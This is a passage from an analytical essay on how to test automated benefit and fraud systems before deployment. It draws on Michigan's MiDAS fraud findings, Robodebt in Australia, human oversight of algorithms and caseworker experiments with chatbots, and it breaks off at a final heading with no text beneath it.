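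The best estimate of the reversal rate is about 70 percent for the whole system and 85 percent for the computer alone. The 2016 cases seem to have been worse than average. If the final total of 40,195 includes them, about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only cases were reversed. The 44 percent rate for cases with an investigator is still very high. It doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest, and staff who decided fraud cases worked from the same logic trees.

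All these percentages are false accusation shares. The false positive rate can't be calculated from them, because the reviewers looked only at people whom the agency had accused. For example, 44,000 false accusations would mean a false positive rate of 20 percent if MiDAS had checked the records of 220,000 honest people, but 2 percent if it had checked 2.2 million.

A reversal also doesn't mean that the person was entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In the cases with staff involvement, 72 percent of the reversals reported by May 2017 were due to income spreading, which the US Labor Department had by then disallowed as proof. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. A few of those people may have cheated without leaving evidence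 that the agency could use. But the agency was checking its own work, so some of the findings it upheld may also be wrong. It is reasonable to count an unproven fraud finding as an error in any case, since the agency needed proof of fraud to impose the penalty.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Counting successful appeals is an easy way to estimate an error rate, but it would have missed most of the errors in Michigan. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 percent, ended in an appeal. Even if the claimants had won every one, the agency would have learned of only 4,955 errors. Its later review found about nine times as many in cases that nobody had appealed.

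Some people didn't appeal because the agency's mail never reached them, which was also why it had accused them of fraud. If a questionnaire goes to an old address, the claimant doesn't answer it and the software finds fraud. The notice explaining how to appeal then goes to the same address. In 46 of the 60 fraud findings the auditor sampled, the claimant had not responded to the agency's request for information, according to Gerdes. Appeal statistics were therefore especially likely to miss one of the most common kinds of error.

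The reversal rates of 58.6 and 3.3 percent in *Mathews* differ so much because the parties divided by different numbers. Both can be correct. Suppose an agency ends benefits for 10,000 people, 565 of them appeal and 331 win. The agency has lost 58.6 percent of the appeals and reversed 3.3 percent of its terminations. The lower figure would be the error rate only if the agency was right about all 9,435 people who didn't appeal, and the higher figure only if it was wrong about them as often as about the people who did. The true error rate is probably somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to be much help.

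Powell discounted these rates partly because of new evidence, such as the fresh medical examinations in roughly 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases in 1973. New evidence is a weaker reason to discount the rates for fraud software. In the Michigan cases with staff involvement, 15 percent of the reversals came from information the agency got by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before accusing anyone.

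Appeals can still provide a warning. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions of all kinds. A rate that high is a good reason to examine a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

### Cases without a known answer

An agency can test a system on old cases without relying on appeals, but it needs to know the right answers to those cases. In the worked example, it was known which of the 100,000 claims were fraudulent. A real agency knows this, at best, for the claims it has investigated. If it investigates only the flagged claims, it will learn that 1,800 of the 6,700 flags were right, but not which of the other 93,300 claims were fraudulent. It therefore can't calculate how much fraud the tool misses, and it has to guess how many claimants are honest before it can estimate the false positive rate.

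Past investigations can also bias a statistical model. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims from restaurant workers and 10,000 from office workers, and 2 percent of each group are fraudulent. Investigators distrust restaurants, so they randomly check 2,000 of the restaurant workers' claims but only 200 of the office workers'. They find 40 frauds among the restaurant workers and 4 among the office workers. If the developers treat every uninvestigated claim as honest, the model will estimate that restaurant workers commit fraud ten times as often as office workers, and a test on the same records will seem to confirm it.

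To learn whether a tool finds fraud or just flags the kinds of claims past investigators chose to check, the agency has to investigate a random sample of all claims, whether or not the tool flags them. This costs money and intrudes on many honest people. At a fraud rate of 2 percent, the agency would have to investigate about 50 people to find each fraudster.

Even a completed investigation may reach the wrong answer. If an agency treats silence as proof of fraud, its files will list claimants who didn't respond as fraudsters. New software that used the same rule would score almost perfectly on those files, but the score would not show whether its decisions were correct. To find out, the agency would have to decide a sample of the old cases again with better evidence, which Michigan did only after the harm was done.

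### Averages and groups

A tool can have a low error rate overall and a very high one in a small group. In the worked example, the tool wrongly flags 5 percent of 98,000 honest claimants. Suppose 8,000 of them have irregular hours or several employers. The tool might wrongly flag 39 percent of this group, or about 3,100 people, and 2 percent of the 90,000 with steady jobs, or 1,800 people. The overall rate would still be 5 percent, but the rate for people with irregular work would be almost eight times that.

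Income spreading probably had this kind of effect. When the agency averaged wages over a quarter, someone who earned the same amount every week lost nothing, but someone laid off halfway through could look like a fraudster. The errors would therefore have fallen mostly on people who had just lost a job, the people unemployment insurance is meant to help. Race may matter too, since Gilman cites studies which found that fraud detection algorithms wrongly accuse Black claimants and members of other marginalized groups at higher rates.

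An agency that wants to treat groups equally also has to choose what to equalize. Suppose the tool has a 5 percent false positive rate and a 90 percent catch rate in two regions, but 4 percent of claims are fraudulent in the first region and 1 percent in the second. The false accusation share is then 57 percent in the first region and 85 percent in the second. Honest people face the same risk of being flagged in both regions, but a flag is much weaker evidence of fraud in the second. Testing cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. The agency should at least report the false positive rate and the false accusation share for each group, which requires enough cases from the smaller groups.

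### Fraud or only a mistake

All these calculations assume that the tool and the test are valid measures of fraud. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer means to measure. It gives the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers often train these on records of new arrests, but police arrest people of different races at different rates, even for crimes that those groups commit about equally often. A model that predicts arrests accurately could therefore still be poor at predicting crime.

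Benefit fraud requires intent. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between records, which can show that the agency paid too much but not that the claimant meant to deceive it. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming for judging intent. Its logic trees instead inferred it from signals such as an unanswered form or a ticked box about needing money. People leave forms unanswered for many reasons, and needing money is a common reason to claim benefits.

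A test that measured the wrong thing could have made MiDAS look good. Suppose that out of 1,000 people whom the software flags, 800 received too much money and 150 of those did so deliberately. The flags are right 80 percent of the time if the agency checks them for overpayment, but only 15 percent of the time if it checks them for fraud. The 80 percent figure might justify a letter asking the person to explain the discrepancy, but it can't justify a fraud penalty, because 850 of the 1,000 people did not commit fraud. The agency should test a flag against the legal finding that leads to the consequence.

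Researchers can test a substitute measure by comparing it with another measure that should track the same concept. Coston and colleagues describe such a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which scores the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home. Removal is an official's decision and may not reflect actual harm. The researchers found that the score also identified children who were more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and argued that removal was therefore a reasonable substitute for harm. The comparison helps only if the second measure doesn't share the faults of the first. Hospital records, for example, might miss injuries to children whose parents avoid doctors.

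Intent to commit benefit fraud has no obvious equivalent of a hospital record. To validate a tool like MiDAS, an agency would probably need trained investigators to interview a random sample of claimants, get weekly wage records from employers and decide each case without seeing the software's answer. Two investigators should review some of the files separately. If they often disagree about whether a claimant meant to cheat, the agency has no reliable answers to test the software against and shouldn't let it decide intent.

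## Whether human review reduces the testing a system needs

An agency whose software isn't accurate enough to decide cases can have it advise an official instead. Many policies demand less of a tool that only advises, because its mistakes should do less harm if a person can stop them. How much less depends on what that person does with the advice. Suppose a tool gives the wrong recommendation in a share e of cases. The official catches a share k of those mistakes, but also spoils a share s of the correct recommendations by changing them. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

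e(1 − k) + (1 − e)s

If a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the official reviewing its recommendations catches 90 percent of the mistakes but wrongly overrides 1 percent of the correct recommendations, 1.9 percent of final decisions are wrong. If the official catches 30 percent of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct recommendations, 11.5 percent are wrong, which is more than the 10 percent that would be wrong without review. An agency that tests a tool less because somebody reviews its output is assuming that the reviewer catches many mistakes and overrides few correct recommendations.

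### From text recognition to automatic decisions

Martin and colleagues use the example of state unemployment insurance to argue that some tools need less scrutiny. In these programs, an adjudicator mainly decides whether a claimant earned enough and lost their job through no fault of their own. The paper ranks possible uses of AI by how much they would probably influence the outcome. Software that turns scanned paper into text is near the bottom, and fully automatic decisions, such as Michigan's fraud findings, are at the top. They argue that scrutiny should rise with a tool's autonomy, and that risk may vary more within a field such as benefits than between fields.

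They support the second claim with examples rather than measured error rates, but it is plausible. Text recognition in a benefits office is more like the text recognition the US Postal Service has used since 1965 than like MiDAS. Treating every tool in the field as dangerous also has drawbacks. If claimants could opt out of software that only checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run a second process for them, which could delay everyone's claims.

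The table follows the order of their spectrum, with invented examples of errors.

| Use | Possible error | What an official needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Reads a wage of $1,100 as $7,100 | The scanned page |
| Document summary | Leaves out why a worker quit | The full document |
| Customer service chatbot | Tells an eligible person not to apply | A record of the conversation |
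| Fraud flag | Flags an honest claim | Evidence about that claim |
| Preliminary decision | Proposes a wrongful denial | Time to judge the case afresh |
| Automatic decision | Denies a valid claim | No official sees the case |

The chatbot doesn't fit well on a scale of influence over official decisions, because a person who believes its wrong answer may never apply, leaving no decision to review. Even text recognition can determine the outcome of a case if the adjudicator reads the converted figure and never opens the scan. A tool's place on the scale therefore depends on how people use it, which an agency can't learn from the vendor's description. Martin and colleagues warn against overreliance on a tool's first answer and recommend evaluating the software together with the people who use it.

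### Policies that count on a reviewer

Human involvement doesn't guarantee a sound decision. Michigan's agency eventually reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part. Yet governments often write rules that assume human involvement is enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that they all assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, which most research contradicts.

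An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official approve every output. Letting officials override the system gives more protection in principle, but it helps only if they know when to do so. Green cites a study in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Some of those judges may have known something that the score left out, but that is unlikely to explain why judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

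None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. Under them, reviewers are generally supposed to understand the tool, consider all the evidence and have the authority to disagree. Green cites experiments in which explanations of a tool's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. He also cites evidence that training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Reviewing can also be harder than deciding, since an agency may have bought the tool because it predicts better than the staff who must find its mistakes.

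The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to a commercial risk score called COMPAS used in criminal sentencing. It allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that the court should have examined its quality more closely if it does.

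### Overrides in Polish job centers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the software scored the answers to 24 questions, some from registration records and the rest from an interview with a counselor. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and a total above 59 put a person in the third profile. In practice, that profile excluded people from most job programs, which may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

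The counselor had the final say, so on paper the tool only advised. Counselors changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles.

The counselors' low override rate was poor evidence that the tool gave people the right profiles. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of the staff said it was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The ministry had also calibrated the scoring to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work.

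In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), the same two sociologists used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff so rarely overruled the tool. They attribute the reluctance partly to policy and to how the job centers were organized. Counselors had to justify their decision only when they rejected a profile. The study also found that some counselors worked around the tool by choosing questionnaire answers that would produce the result they wanted, rather than openly correcting it.

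The 4 percent figure therefore understates how much staff influenced the results, and counting overrides is a poor way to monitor review. An agency would record a counselor who manipulated the answers as agreeing with the software, just like a colleague who accepted the profile without thinking. Both probably happened, since GISWatch reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The agency needs cases with known answers to estimate k and s.

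### Experiments with language models

In the most relevant experiment for benefits work, reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for public benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance with expert-checked answers. A control group worked unaided, while the others saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied how many of the suggestions were correct.

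| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Good suggestions from the chatbot helped caseworkers a great deal, but those given almost perfect suggestions still scored about 20 points lower than if they had copied them. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers also relied on the chatbot when they shouldn't have. On easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by well over half.

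Both mistakes probably happened because the caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. How accurate they thought the chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it actually was. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

These results give rough values for k and s. Across the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered about 20 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 73 percent when it was right. So they caught about 20 percent of the errors and spoiled 27 percent of the correct answers. With a chatbot that was right on 85 percent of such questions, they would get 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.27, or about 35 percent, wrong. That is much better than the 62 percent they got wrong unaided, but their review would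 more than double the chatbot's own error rate of 15 percent.

How accurate a tool must be before it helps also depends on how well people do without it. On easy questions, caseworkers scored 75 percent unaided, about 85 percent with a correct suggestion and about 30 percent with a wrong one. The chatbot would have to be right on about 82 percent of these questions to avoid lowering caseworkers' scores ((75 − 30) ÷ (85 − 30)). Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a tool could improve average accuracy while making staff less accurate on routine cases they already handle well.

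The experiment doesn't show how officials would perform. These caseworkers advise applicants across many programs and do not decide eligibility. On average, they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. An eligibility specialist with the policy manual open might catch more errors, though perhaps not with a long queue of cases waiting.

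Other recent experiments also find that people follow bad advice, but at very different rates. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 percent. An agency therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will have the same error rate as the people in a study. The figures also don't count problems that people miss because a system fails to flag them.

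Small amounts of extra work also affect whether people correct a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. The Polish rule similarly made disagreeing more work than agreeing, because only a disagreement needed justifying.

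### Review that works better

Some evidence supports the view that the problem is badly designed review, and that better designs would catch more errors. Green himself cites experiments in which people did better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He also cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also decided before seeing the advice, which may help explain why they rarely switched to wrong answers. But that experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so it can't show how much the order helped.

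Giving reviewers arguments to examine may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's guess moved their judgments toward it. Those who saw the guess without arguments were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also saw arguments were more accurate when the guess was wrong, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. This result is more encouraging than the experiments on explanations that Green cites, perhaps because people can check an argument for themselves.

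Reviewers' expertise probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the nine had used paid online workers, who had little reason to examine a recommendation carefully. Green may therefore be too pessimistic about experienced officials working on familiar cases. But Gosciak and colleagues tested people who do this kind of work for a living, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

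There is little research on human review in benefits agencies. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) find that existing studies don't establish which review techniques work in benefits programs or what training reviewers need. They recommend giving reviewers enough time, the power to overturn decisions and tools that present the relevant information, and then monitoring whether the review works. All of this costs money. Asking officials to decide before they see the tool's recommendation may cost the most, because they then do most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

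### Testing the person and the tool together

If an agency counts human review as a safeguard, it should validate the official and the tool together. The *Mathews* test depends partly on the probable value of a safeguard, and the agency can't know the value of review from the tool's accuracy alone. Green proposes that before agencies adopt a tool, they show evidence that their planned oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. He would also require public review and approval of that evidence.

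A basic study would give the same closed cases, with answers that experts had established, to officials working with the tool and to others working without it. The agency would also record what the tool recommended. It could then see whether the tool improves on the officials' unaided work and whether officials using the tool improve on its recommendations. A system could pass the first comparison and fail the second, as the chatbots in Los Angeles mostly did. In that case, the agency should redesign the review or stop treating it as a reason for less testing.

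Measuring k is difficult for a tool that is fairly good. If it is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a study of 1,000 cases will contain only about 20 errors. If the officials catch half of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 28 to 72 percent. The agency can narrow the interval by planting errors among the test cases. With 200 errors, it would be about 43 to 57 percent. Officials who meet many planted errors might become more suspicious than they would be in normal work, so the agency should ideally spread the planted errors over a longer period.

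Evidence that officials catch the tool's errors can justify a smaller study of the tool itself. If they catch 90 percent of its errors and wrongly overturn almost none of its correct recommendations, review removes about nine-tenths of the expected harm, so fixing a fault in the tool prevents only about a tenth as much harm as it would without review. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent, the agency should assume 28 percent, at least where a mistake could ruin someone.

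The study's conditions should match those of the job, including the number of cases per day, though the job's conditions may change after deployment. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, studied the real chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles experiment and found that it helped newer staff most, so it may help an experienced team less. During the evaluation's 14-week pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. An agency that measured only the first week could misjudge the tool's benefits and risks.

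## What testing before deployment adds to appeals afterwards

Under the second *Mathews* factor, courts consider what a further safeguard would add to the procedures people already have. For decisions about benefits, those procedures are usually notice and a chance to appeal. An appeal reviews one person's case, while a validation study tests the system once for everybody. How much the study adds depends on how many errors appeals would miss or correct too late, and on whether the errors have a common cause.

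Suppose software sends out 100,000 debt notices, and one faulty rule makes 60,000 of them wrong. If 5 percent of the wrongly billed people appeal and all of them win, appeals correct 3,000 errors and leave 57,000. The next person billed wrongly under the same rule has to file a new appeal. If the agency finds and fixes the rule before deployment, it prevents all 60,000 errors. But some errors, such as employers' typing mistakes, have no common cause. The agency can use testing to estimate how common these are, but someone still has to review each case to correct it.

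An appeal can also fix a fault that affects many people, if the agency applies the ruling to everyone in the same position. Australia's government passed up about 29 opportunities to do this with the debt recovery system known as Robodebt.

### Who appeals and how long correction takes

In Michigan, people appealed at most about a tenth of the fraud findings that the agency or a judge could have overturned. Gilman reports that most of the accused learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed, and that the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. Even people who get the notice in time may assume that the computer is right, or decide that a small debt isn't worth the trouble of appealing. Those who do appeal are probably more likely to have kept their records or found a lawyer, so the people least able to pay a debt they don't owe may also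 be the least likely to contest it.

Winning also takes time, and the harm continues in the meantime. Gilman notes that remedies for due process violations arrive years after the injury, and some of the Michigan lawsuits ran for more than a decade. A test that catches the error before deployment spares claimants this delay, because the wrong notice never goes out.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of social security. Justice Murphy (2021) describes the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The law based a person's entitlement on income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office for a longer period, often a year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than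 the person's reported earnings, the system inferred an overpayment. Michigan's software did much the same with quarterly wages.

Under simplified, invented rules, a casual worker can claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at A$1,600 each, earning A$20,800, and claims nothing. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights, so she claims the benefit, truthfully reports no earnings and correctly receives A$6,500.

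The system divides A$20,800 by 26 and treats the result, A$800, as her income for every fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been A$500 − 0.5 × (A$800 − A$100), or A$150. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$350 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$4,550. With the 10 percent penalty that the real system could add, the bill is A$5,005, although she owes nothing.

Such workers were not unusual. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student might work full time over the summer and live on benefits during term.

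The government had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that the result was about right. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, identified five changes from earlier practice, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Tax data became the main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Averaging became automatic when the recipient supplied no better evidence. Officials planned to run most reviews online, with little or no staff involvement, and to go back about five years.

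The remaining change reversed the burden of proof. Previously, compliance officers examined the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, a person received an automatic letter about the discrepancy and had to explain it by a set date or face a debt. The casual worker above would have had to find pay slips or bank statements from years earlier, which she had had no reason to keep. Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty getting these records.

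The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It collected the money by reducing current benefits, seizing tax refunds, taking funds from bank accounts and hiring debt collectors. People told the court of financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as cheats. The Robodebt Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

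### What officials knew beforehand

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of the policy and legislation. In late 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that a debt calculated by "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand.

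Neither finding stopped the proposal. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief saying that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to ministers for approval in March did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. The Commission found that one senior official had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet and that Morrison had allowed it to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. Justice Beach (2026) reproduces the Commission's account of this episode in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

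Human Services then ran a pilot. The Commission called the results "alarming" because they implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would end in debts that were based on averaging and probably inaccurate. Senior managers nevertheless measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and their 2016 reports to the minister left out the problems staff had raised.

### Twenty-nine rulings and two settlements

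People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions on their merits. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. That is roughly one ruling for every 15,000 people the government eventually pursued, though the count excludes later appeals. Those few cases were enough to identify the fault, but the rulings did little for everyone else.

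The rulings had so little effect partly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions from its first tier, so hardly anyone could read them. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on. An appeal by either department to the second tier would have made the cases public, so it was easier to accept the losses and avoid publicity. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017, but the Commission found that both departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman.

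In November 2019, more than four years after the launch, the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, *Amato v Commonwealth*. It agreed to declarations that a debt based on averaging was invalid, because the information before the decision maker could not establish that the person owed it. A class action named after Katherine Prygodicz had begun eight days earlier. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts, and it settled the class action on the first day of trial. Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021 and called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". He thought there was little evidence that senior officials had known they were breaking the law.

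The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class then sought to reopen the case, alleging misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payments. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

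Most people who repaid money on an averaged debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. People who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt launched. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government would introduce a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. Refunds and the two settlements could together cost about A$1.4 billion, which is most of what the original package was supposed to save.

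### What a test would have found, and at what cost

Testing Robodebt's accuracy would have been cheap because the department already had cases with known answers. For each of the first three tax years in the plan, staff had manually reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies. The department could have run the averaging rule on those files and compared the results. Fresh reviews of 1,000 files, at an assumed and fairly generous A$500 each, would have cost A$500,000, or a little over A$1 for each person the department later pursued.

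A much smaller study would have cast doubt on the method. If 95 of 100 randomly chosen debts differ from the manual calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is roughly 89 to 98 percent. An agency needs a large sample to tell a 2 percent error rate from a 3 percent one, but 100 cases are enough to show that a method nearly always gives the wrong amount.

The 95 percent figure is the share of debts that differed from the manual amount, so a bill that was A$5 too high may count the same as one for A$5,000 that the person didn't owe. It also doesn't show how often averaging made the debt too small. The 60 percent figure from the pilot is the share of interventions likely to rely on averaging, not an error rate. If both figures had held for the whole program, about 57 percent of interventions (0.60 × 0.95) would have produced the wrong amount. That is far too many for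 automatic debt collection, though an agency deciding what to repair would also need to know how large the errors were and who suffered them.

The files already reviewed would probably have made the system look better than it was. The Commission thought those files had yielded most of the overpayments for those years, so the remaining files would have contained fewer real debts. A careful tester would have added a random sample of the unreviewed files and reported the results separately for people with steady and irregular work. That comparison should have made the cause of the errors obvious, since averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight and fails for almost everyone else.

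### Wrong amounts and unlawful decisions

The overview of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found two faults in the system that are easy to confuse. A system has a fault of accuracy when it gives a different result from the one the person's true circumstances require, and a fault of legality when the agency has no legal basis for deciding the way it does, even if the amount is right.

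Under the same invented rules, suppose three workers each earn A$20,800 in a year and collect A$6,500 in benefits over 13 fortnights. None reports earnings for those fortnights or answers the letter.

| When the worker earned the money | True debt | System's bill before penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only in fortnights without benefits | A$0 | A$4,550 |
| Only in fortnights with benefits | A$6,500 | A$4,550 |
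| Evenly over the whole year | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |

The first worker is honest, the other two failed to report income, and all three get the same bill because the annual total doesn't show when anyone worked. The third bill is for the correct amount, but the decision to issue it is still invalid under Murphy's declarations unless the agency has other evidence that this worker earned a steady income. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that officials had to be satisfied that the person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an average over a year couldn't show. In the class action, the government argued that it could keep money from people who really had been overpaid, even though its method was invalid. The settlement left that argument undecided.

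An accuracy test alone can therefore fail to show that a method is unlawful. Suppose 97 percent of recipients had earned steady incomes. Averaging would have given nearly all recipients the right bill, and an agency might reasonably have accepted a 3 percent error rate with good appeals. It would still have had no legal basis for relying on the average alone. An agency may weigh the cost of reducing errors against the benefit, but that discretion doesn't extend to breaking the statute.

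To check that a system is legal, the agency has to compare its rules with the law. It could list each rule next to the provision that authorizes it, and have lawyers who did not help design the system check the list. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt believed that a section of the Social Security Act permitted averaging, but it permitted a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. A lawyer could have corrected this mistake without seeing any claimant's file. The reviewers should also work through hypothetical cases, such as the worker who earned everything in half the year, and decide what the law requires before they look at the system's answer.

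Lawyers sometimes disagree, and an agency can seek out a convenient opinion. In 2017 Social Services obtained new advice that the Commission regarded as cover. If the law is really in doubt, the agency should ask the legislature to change it or a court to settle it before using the system on thousands of people. Murphy similarly argued that the government could have appealed the tribunal's rulings if it thought they were wrong. But legal review would not have stopped the Dutch childcare repayment rule, which the Council of State upheld until 2019.

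### Whether officials would have acted

The Australian government had the results of something close to a test before it launched Robodebt, which is the most awkward fact for anyone who wants to require testing. It also had legal advice and, soon afterwards, the pilot. The same officials would probably have ignored another study. The government later hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consulting firm, to help fix parts of the system, but never took delivery of its critical report. Michigan wasn't much better. Gilman reports that the agency's managers complained about administrative law judges who criticized the fraud software, and that a senior official in the hearing system then put pressure on those judges.

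If officials have only a one-in-ten chance of acting on a study, it is worth about a tenth as much as if they were certain to act. Its value therefore depends on who sees the result and what happens if it is bad. Robodebt's designers could remove the word "averaging" from a Cabinet paper because few people outside the two departments knew about the advice. Launching the system would have been much harder if a published report had shown that 95 percent of its debts were the wrong amount, or if a rule had required independent approval of the results before deployment.

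Secrecy is only part of the explanation, since the system ran for almost three more years after heavy public criticism began in late 2016. By then the government had counted on the savings and publicly defended the method. Officials may find it easier to abandon a proposal than a running program, which is another reason to test early. They can also respond to evidence after deployment, as Michigan's director did, but only almost two years after the launch.

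The Commission's recommendations address this problem mostly by making bad news harder to hide. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that agencies document the assumptions behind promised savings. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. It wanted departments to track important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal's successor to publish them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

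None of the Commission's 56 recommendations explicitly requires an agency to measure a system's error rate before deployment. The Commission recommends "specific testing" to keep new programs focused on recipients, but doesn't specify what an agency must measure or what result would be good enough. This gap is notable because the Commission itself warned that the "speed and scale at which AI can be deployed" could make future failures worse, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

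### What appeals do that tests cannot

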